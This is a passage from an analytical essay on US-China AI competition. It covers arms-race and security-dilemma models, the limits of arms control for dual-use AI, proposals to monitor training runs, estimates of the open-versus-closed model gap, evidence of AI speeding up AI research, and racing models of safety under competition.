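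American executives could be sincere about China and still be wrong, as McKenna was. The case for taking China seriously rests on China's own actions, whatever the executives say. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and China's armed forces have planned for AI ever since.

### Chinese companies and the party-state

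The merchants-of-death thesis assumes that companies are independent enough to manipulate their governments, which is less true in China. Chinese companies lobby too, but they cannot fund rival candidates for a legislature, and a Chinese developer would find it very hard to defy its country's military in public as Anthropic did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment.

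The party-state's direction is only one influence on China's AI industry. Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, objects to treating the contest as one between liberal democracy and "techno-autocracy", and proposes "techno-federalism", which examines how central government, local governments and markets interact. Chinese cities and provinces compete for companies by offering them money and land. A new data centre may therefore reflect a mayor's ambitions more than a plan made in Beijing, but an American analyst could not tell the difference from a satellite image.

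Chinese companies' goals differ from the state's too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, which national plans mention only cautiously. These companies have much less money than their American rivals. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics because of their constraints and Beijing's priorities. The companies might welcome a Chinese version of the race story, since it would be a good argument for more state support. Transformer's interviewees saw little sign of such a story, at least about AGI.

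### Investment that would happen anyway

Much American investment in AI is a response to competition among American companies, not to China. *The three main doctrines* says that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing for customers if China had no AI companies. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, noting that most AI breakthroughs come from industry rather than governments.

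Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races helps to show what follows from this. Let x and y be American and Chinese investment in AI. They change over time according to

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own existing spending slows it down. The constants g and h measure the pressure on each country to spend regardless of how much either already spends. Richardson used them for standing grievances, but they can also represent commercial demand. The two countries drive each other's spending up without limit only if kl is greater than ab.

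If American companies would invest the same amount without China, k is zero and there can be no such spiral, though China may still respond to American investment. For example, if a and b are both 1, l is 0.5, g is 10 and h is 2, American investment settles at 10 and Chinese investment at 7, of which 5 is a response to the United States. American investment would stay at 10 even if China stopped investing altogether, but every dollar the United States cut would lead China to cut 50 cents.

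Lobbying can change this by giving the American government a reason to react. If k rises from zero to 0.5, American investment settles at about 14.7 and Chinese investment at 9.3. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how talk of a race could turn a one-sided response into a mutual one. Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that such talk could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and there are small signs of this in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China.

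Germany's fleet was certainly a challenge to Britain, but the early contracts for its 1908 warships also seem to have been partly commercial. Britain's naval attaché said he had reported that the Germans were starting the ships early to provide work for their shipyards during a depression. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, told the German parliament that ordering early had secured a better price. The British government still responded with eight dreadnoughts. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, explained that what mattered about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said or intended. A Chinese official could likewise judge an American data centre by what it could be used for, even if its owners built it to sell chatbots.

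## When civilian and military AI investment look the same

An official who judges a foreign data centre by its possible uses faces a problem similar to one that Jervis (1978) described for weapons in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma varies greatly, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

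The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. A state then cannot protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and they cannot tell whether it plans to attack. The dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and the weapons differ, because a peaceful state can build fortifications without frightening anyone, while an aggressor has to buy something else, which reveals its intentions. The other two combinations fall in between. If attack has the advantage but the weapons differ, peaceful states can still recognise each other by what they buy. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states will misread each other, but their mistakes are less dangerous.

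Jervis's observer knows that a rival is arming and only has to work out why, but with a dual-use technology the observer may not know whether the rival is arming at all. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that this question has to come first, since a warehouse of chips can't sensibly be called offensive or defensive. AI itself also favours neither attack nor defence. Similar software could guide a missile or the interceptor sent to destroy it, so the balance between attack and defence depends on which weapons states put the software in.

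### Battleships and data centres as evidence

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival seeks military dominance, and then sees the rival start a battleship programme. A rival seeking dominance would do this with probability 0.9 and a peaceful one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, the chance that the rival seeks dominance is now

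(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

If the government sees a large data centre instead, its estimate of the probability that the rival seeks dominance rises only to 31 percent. A rival seeking dominance would still build one with probability 0.9, but a peaceful rival would build one with probability 0.85 because data centres make money. The table shows the same calculation for more trusting and more suspicious governments, and for a rival that does not build.

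| Starting estimate | Battleships | No battleships | Data centre | No data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 79% | 5% | 31% | 22% |
| 70% | 95% | 21% | 71% | 61% |

Commercial building gives little reason for alarm. Seeing the battleships built multiplies the odds of hostile aims by nine, while seeing the data centre built multiplies them by only 1.06. It would take about 38 data centres to match one battleship programme, even if each were separate evidence, and a single commercial boom could explain them all.

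It follows, though, that holding back on AI investment does little to reassure a rival. A government that cancels its battleships saves money and cuts its rival's suspicion from 30 percent to 5, whereas one that gives up data centres loses much of the economic benefit of AI and cuts suspicion only to 22 percent. Seeing a data centre built also tends not to change people's minds. An official who starts at 10 percent and a colleague who starts at 70 can disagree almost as much afterwards as they did before.

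The probabilities are invented, and the calculation covers only the rival's aims. A government might fear a new data centre even if it learns nothing from it about the rival's intentions, because the data centre can increase the harm that a hostile rival could do. Spicer reasoned this way about German shipyards in 1909.

### The dead zone for arms control

Rivals that are unsure of each other's intentions can sometimes still agree to limit a technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why this happens for some technologies and not others. One factor is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's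 uses are harder to tell apart.

The other factor is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration makes inspections more dangerous for the host country. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about other military drones, the host's capacity to make more of them in wartime, and its companies' trade secrets, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

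Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes in total. The table counts the episodes that produced some kind of arms control agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 of 2 (e.g. long-range missiles from 1970) | 16 of 16 (e.g. warships) |
| Hard to distinguish | 3 of 6 (e.g. nuclear technology) | 1 of 5 (biological weapons from 1953) |

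They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for verifying compliance. By contrast, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' fleets without inspections, because heavy guns and thick armour made a warship hard to mistake for a merchant ship.

The most persuasive evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on missile limits in the 1960s but succeeded in the 1970s. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The Americans could now tell the two apart, so they stopped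 asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in the SALT treaties.

Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans, who considered it civilian, could not find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems. Bad relations cannot fully explain the failures, since the two governments signed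 SALT II in 1979 and abolished their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. They may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than they wanted those missiles, but the negotiating records show that verification was a real obstacle.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would probably need to see a system's code and training data to tell whether it was military. That access could expose a company's most valuable secrets. It could also reveal weaknesses in weapons that the agreement did not cover, because armed forces are putting AI into so many systems.

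This forecast is plausible, but the data support it less directly than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is mostly that kind of technology. The dead zone also contains only five episodes. One is motor vehicles, which they count as strong support although they list no attempt to limit such vehicles. That leaves cyber weapons, drones and satellites as the cases in which governments considered limits but agreed on none.

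The dead zone theory is about treaties, not war. The superpowers never banned anti-satellite weapons, but they never fought over them either. If the theory is right about AI, the United States and China will have to manage their competition without the kind of treaty that limited battleships and missiles. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the two countries could agree to limit behaviour instead, for example by ruling out certain attacks. Violations would be easier to see than breaches of a limit on weapons, but only after an attack had already done damage.

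### Where outsiders can still tell the difference

Civilian and military AI are harder to tell apart at some stages than at others. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, looks at four stages: what goes into a model, what it can do, what system it becomes part of, and how people deploy it.

Outsiders can learn least from the inputs to AI, which are algorithms, data and chips. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low and that of data as low. Developers first train a model on a vast general dataset and then adapt it with a much smaller one, which reveals more about the model's purpose. A model adapted with satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, is probably for military use. Civilian and military chips are slightly easier to tell apart, because battlefield equipment often needs durable chips more than fast ones. But intelligence analysis, military planning and weapons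 research can all run on the same chips as a chatbot.

As a model improves, its abilities become harder to classify as civilian or military. A narrow program that steers a car has few other uses, while a general model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help army medics decide whom to treat first. Developers are trying to make their models more general, so this problem will probably get worse.

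Hardware is the clearest guide to a rival's military intentions. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American defence system against short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea, because it would have been little use against Russian missiles and was evidently meant for Iran's. A promise about software could not have been as convincing. A government worried about its rival's AI should therefore learn more from watching drones, ships and exercises than from counting data centres.

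AI could weaken this evidence too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe point out that a warship without a crew needs no living quarters. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship. Intelligence services in the 1920s could recognise a warship by its guns and armour, but identifying an armed cargo ship might require finding out what is in its containers.

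Deployment best distinguishes military from civilian AI investment when soldiers and civilians use different models. Hickey thought in 2024 that armed forces had hardly begun to use general-purpose models, so civilian progress did little to help them. This is much less true now. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 was about military use of the company's existing models, not a separate military product.

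### How governments treat their companies

Two countries can build the same technology and cause very different amounts of alarm. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), notes that the United States worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Kot argues that how easily foreigners can tell civilian from military activity depends on a country's political economy as well as on the technology. Telling them apart is harder if private companies have to serve the state's goals, or if the civilian and military industries share technology and suppliers.

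Under Xi Jinping, China made military–civil fusion a national strategy in 2016 to pool civilian and military technology, money and people. Kot cites a study of 273 companies and institutions that supplied AI-related equipment to the Chinese military in 2020. About 61 percent were private technology companies, most of them small and recently founded. But fusion was far from complete. According to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016.

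American export policy changed over the same period. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to export computers above a certain power to China, and the threshold was three and a half times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. This rule made sense only if officials could tell the two apart. From 2019, officials increasingly put individual companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese entries listed for aiding the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022, the United States stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers of the most advanced chips and restricted sales to the whole country.

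The sequence fits Kot's theory, but it also fits a simpler one. If American officials came to fear China for other reasons, they would have tightened controls anyway and more readily believed that every Chinese company served the army. Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot distinguish between these explanations. The 1980s show that hostility matters a great deal. The United States was then selling China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so officials had little reason to care which Chinese buyers were civilian.

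The same two tests apply to how China sees American companies, though Kot does not examine this. American civilian and military industries are at least as closely connected as China's. Kot cites research that the United States is ahead of China in mixing public and private institutions in defence innovation, and notes that Chinese strategists studied the American system closely when they designed their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships in which defence contractors and prominent AI companies build military applications with frontier models. By 2026 the Pentagon was also dealing with the AI companies directly.

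American companies are much more independent of the state. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions was costly, and a company under government control would have been very unlikely to do it. The refusal is therefore strong evidence of Anthropic's independence, but much weaker evidence about the United States. A Chinese planner mainly needs to know whether the American military can get a frontier model from someone, and OpenAI was willing to supply one. Each government has fairly good reason to treat the other's AI companies as possible military suppliers, so better communication alone would not remove the suspicion.

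### An AI cartel

In their chapter for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common rules for weapons that use AI. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep records of their reasoning that auditors could follow. Members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the rules.

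They think states would join because a weapon has to be visible to deter anyone, and visible weapons are easier to limit later. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments are major customers and can insist on the standard. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also do some of the enforcement, as customs officers do for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that fund wars off the market.

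The watermark relies on members to be honest, since a state could pass off a military system as civilian by leaving the mark off. The cartel would make declared weapons easier to count, but an unmarked data centre would be as ambiguous as before. To catch cheats, auditors would have to examine civilian systems, which would again create the risk of espionage that put AI in the dead zone.

The history of missiles is also less encouraging than it first appears. Government decisions did separate missiles from space rockets, but the superpowers buried their missiles to protect them, and easier verification was a side effect. Armed forces could separate some of their AI from civilian systems for a similar reason, since isolated networks are harder to spy on. Watermarks have no such military benefit, and special chips and extra paperwork would slow down armed forces that want to adopt commercial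 models quickly.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if cheating brought a large enough advantage. For the cartel to work, any secret advantage would have to be small and short-lived, the rules would have to keep companies' secrets safe, and reaching AGI first could not give a country the power to eliminate its rivals. They expect leads to be short, and they expect breakthroughs to be public because private companies want customers to know about them. The expectation that breakthroughs will be public now looks doubtful, because the OpenAI system that prompted the company's pause in September 2026 was an internal research model, not a product.

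### Monitoring large training runs

Compute may offer a way around the dead zone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, along with power and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Hickey suggests tracing the machines that print the most advanced chips, much as nuclear inspectors trace uranium. In 2024, only the Dutch company ASML made these machines.

Fujimoto and Benz are more sceptical. They point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will be harmful. Both views can be right, because it is possible to estimate roughly how much training a country is doing from its chips and electricity use, but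 not what the training is for.

An agreement that covered all large training runs would not need to establish whether each one was civilian or military. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Data centre operators would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories. The deal would give each country warning of the other's large training runs without limiting them. This is an important advantage, because a cap on training would also hold back civilian AI, whereas the naval treaties did not hold back merchant shipping.

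Declarations would also make a state's behaviour better evidence of its intentions. Suppose that inspectors would catch an undeclared training run in a given year with probability 0.4 if the rival sought dominance, and with probability 0.05 if it was peaceful but had, say, a disobedient company. If a government initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that its rival sought dominance, catching an undeclared run would raise that estimate to 77 percent, nearly as much as a battleship programme would. A year without catching one would lower it to 21 percent, and three such years would lower it to about 10 percent if each year counted as independent evidence. A peaceful state could then reassure its rival without giving up its data centres.

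Daley is less optimistic about whether the two governments would accept the inspections. The records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work. Better AI would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same records. The inspected state would then hand over less, and the other state would become more suspicious and demand more.

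The superpowers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

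Daley mainly recommends designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and to let that state check what the inspectors took away. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile government. The size of a training run will also become a less reliable measure of a model's abilities, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, and some models improve when they have more time to reason, without new training.

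Even a perfect monitoring system would work only if both governments agreed to take part. Advance warning helps a country that expects to be surprised, but a country that thinks a secret breakthrough could put it permanently ahead would lose by giving warning, and Daley concedes that it would have no incentive to join.

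## What a lead in AI is worth, and what follows from not knowing

Whether a government would give warning of a breakthrough depends on what it thinks the breakthrough is worth. Before 1914, naval planners had a fairly good idea of what a lead in battleships was worth. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1914 that when every weapon on one side can fire at every weapon on the other, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16, so by Lanchester's rule the British line was about three times as strong ((28/16)² ≈ 3.1).

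The rule was only a rough guide. Britain had the larger fleet at Jutland but lost more ships and men than Germany, partly because three of its battlecruisers blew up. Even so, the German fleet went home and Britain kept up its blockade, which was broadly the purpose of having a larger fleet. No similar rule exists for AI. If one country's models are three months ahead, nobody knows whether that would help it win a war or sell more software.

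### How large the lead is

The best public measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. This gap grows by a day every day until a better open model shrinks it, so one reading is weak evidence of a trend.

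The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

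| Measure | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability, best open models | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

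None of these figures directly measures China's position relative to America's. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, further back than Kimi. More importantly, the figures leave out unreleased models. If an American company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waited only one month, a measured gap of three months would mean a real gap of six. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

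The figures also don't measure military power. To use a model, an army needs enough chips to run it at scale, equipment that can use its output, and soldiers who know when to trust it. The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 percent in China. A country could therefore be three months behind in the quality of its best model and much further behind in how much work its models can do.

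### If AI speeds up its own development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A three-month lead would be far too short in ordinary software, but it might be enough if AI did the research that produced better AI, because the leader would then improve faster than the follower. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points to two widely cited essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, on how rapid progress could make even a small early lead decisive.

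A simple model shows what this would take. Let x be a country's AI capability, t be time in years, and suppose that

dx/dt = xᵖ,

where p measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. If p is 1, a follower three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If p is less than 1, perhaps because discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, the follower gradually closes the gap in proportion. If p is more than 1, the leader pulls away. With p equal to 2, capability shoots up towards infinity at a particular date. One year before that date, a country with a three-month lead is 25 percent more capable than its rival. One month before, it is four times as capable. Shortages of chips and electricity would stop any real country from following the curve to its end, but the leader might not need to get that far.

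The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

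Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public part relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on that index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, but the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

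Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, such as writing a faster program, rather than tasks without them, such as planning a military campaign or judging an enemy's intentions. METR studied one American company, so its assessment cannot show whether Chinese developers have sped up too.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, a doubling of speed is not the runaway growth in the model. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth a year of ordinary progress, which is valuable but probably not decisive. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making one field of military science advance ten times as fast, and a six-month lead would then be worth five years. The important unknown is whether the speed-up will keep growing, and one year of data from one company is not enough to tell.

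Foreign governments would also find the speed-up hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A Chinese official who relied on public releases might therefore underestimate Anthropic's progress, and one who had read that the best evidence was secret might overestimate it.

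### If power comes from using AI widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its whole economy, which takes decades. The country that gains most usually has the largest number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different industries, even if another country has the best scientists or dominates the newest industry.

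Ding studies three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise during the first, Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery than to Britain's dominance of cotton textiles, which historians often credit. Britain had many skilled mechanics who could build, install and repair the machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to American factories' wide use of machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and to a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japanese companies took about half the world market for semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding thinks a major reason is that American businesses and universities spread computing more widely.

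Three cases are few, and the countries differed in many other ways. The theory also explains economic power over decades better than the outcome of a particular war. Germany's lead in chemicals did not make it the world's largest economy, but a German process for making ammonia from air let the country keep making explosives after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. A narrow lead can matter a great deal if war comes while the lead lasts. AI might also spread faster than machine tools did, since it can do some of the adapting itself.

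*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) builds on Ding's description of AI competition as a sprint to an advanced system followed by a marathon of adoption. Winning the sprint only starts a stream of benefits, which accidents and misuse reduce. Suppose that an advance brings each country benefits of 10 a year. The country that gets it first loses 4 a year to accidents, while its rival gets it six months later but loses only 2. The leader then nets 6 a year and the follower 8. Two years after the leader gets the advance, each country has accumulated 12, and the follower is ahead from then on.

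Armed forces face the same adoption problem. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

It isn't clear which country this theory favours. China's AI+ policy promotes diffusion, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how cheap open models and China's strength in electronics and networks could make China the default supplier of AI for factories in developing countries. But Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) predicts that each country will lead in some areas, with American companies providing the most advanced services and Chinese companies putting slightly weaker models into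 machines and infrastructure.

If Ding is right, a government that learned of a rival's breakthrough would have years to respond, and would do better to train engineers than to mobilise an army.

### If leads do not last

A lead may be worth little because others soon copy it. Chinese developers train their models on American models' answers, and they can rent computing power abroad. Rhodium Group expects China to match Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, within months. Spies can also steal a model. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House collection that AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. He cites a reported break-in at OpenAI in 2023 and the alleged theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national. He concludes that, by default, other states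 will not be far behind the United States, and that their main constraint will be how much computing power they have for adapting and running AI.

Open release spreads capabilities even without theft. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and three days later it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing them could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American ones. Releasing the weights was partly a way around the chip shortage, but it also made the model available to every other government.

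But the leader can stay ahead even if others eventually match each advance. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The value of a lead then depends on how much the leader can do in the few months before others catch up.

Cybersecurity is one area where those months could be useful. In an Epoch AI test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. Closed models could probably do this some months earlier, so their owners had time to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model that exploits them. They could also have used the time to break into a rival's computers. A short lead can therefore be useful without being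 decisive, and how a government uses it matters at least as much as how long it lasts.

### The bet on being first

Suppose that being first to some advanced form of AI is worth 100 if it proves decisive and nothing otherwise. Racing costs 5 and raises a country's chance of being first by 0.4. If q is the probability that being first is decisive, racing pays when

0.4 × q × 100 > 5,

which means that q has to be more than 12.5 percent. A hawk who puts q at 30 percent expects a net gain of 7 from racing, while a sceptic who puts it at 5 percent expects a net loss of 3. They can agree about the size of the prize, the cost and the state of the technology, and still recommend opposite policies.

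The rival faces the same choice. Suppose each country has an even chance of being first if both race or neither does, and a country racing alone has a 90 percent chance. The table shows what a country can expect in each case.

| Chance that being first is decisive | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 22 | 3 | 10 |
| 5% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

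Two hawkish governments will both race, because racing is better for each whatever the other does. Each gets 10, but would have got 15 if both had held back. Two sceptical governments will both hold back. If only one is hawkish, it races alone unless the other sees its effort and concludes that the prize is real. Rendall and colleagues' worry that an American sprint could provoke China into racing fits this last case.

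The threshold falls as the prize grows. If being first is worth 1,000 instead of 100, racing is worthwhile as soon as q is more than 1.25 percent. People who think the whole future is at stake can therefore justify racing on a very small probability. But they should also count the risk of disaster. If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 200, the expected loss from racing rises from 5 to 9, and the threshold for a prize of 100 rises from 12.5 to 22.5 percent. A larger disaster would raise the threshold further.

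Nobody has a reliable estimate of q. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security experts, and none was confident of predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told them that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. METR's findings make continuing acceleration more plausible, so they should raise a sceptic's estimate somewhat. A hawk should lower theirs in light of Ding's cases and the speed of copying. None of this evidence is strong enough to put every reasonable person's estimate on the same side of 12.5 percent.

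### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

Formal models of technology races suggest that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

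Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If the other team wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the loser minds the other team winning. Suppose that there are two teams and both know that one is ahead in skill by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That choice is worth about s − Δ to the follower, whereas accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, which leaves a chance of disaster of

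1 − Δ/e

whenever the gap is smaller than e. For bitter enemies, with e equal to 1, a gap of 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. Close races are the dangerous ones.

Suppose that neither team knows its own skill or the other's, and that each could be anywhere between 0 and 2. With e equal to 1, both teams choose full safety and there is no disaster, because cutting corners would win a team only a few extra races and would add danger to all the races it won. If both teams know the gap, they cut corners exactly when the race is close, and the average chance of disaster is about 42 percent. When skill can vary only between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any skill levels and 67 percent if both know the gap.

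This result depends on what the teams would otherwise believe. Teams without information correctly believe that the gap could be large or small, but real governments often have a definite belief that is wrong. If the true gap is 0.8 but both sides think it is 0.1, the leader will needlessly cut its safety to 0.1, and learning the truth would reduce the chance of disaster from 90 percent to 20 percent. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager similarly find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that knowing a rival's position can either raise or lower the risk.

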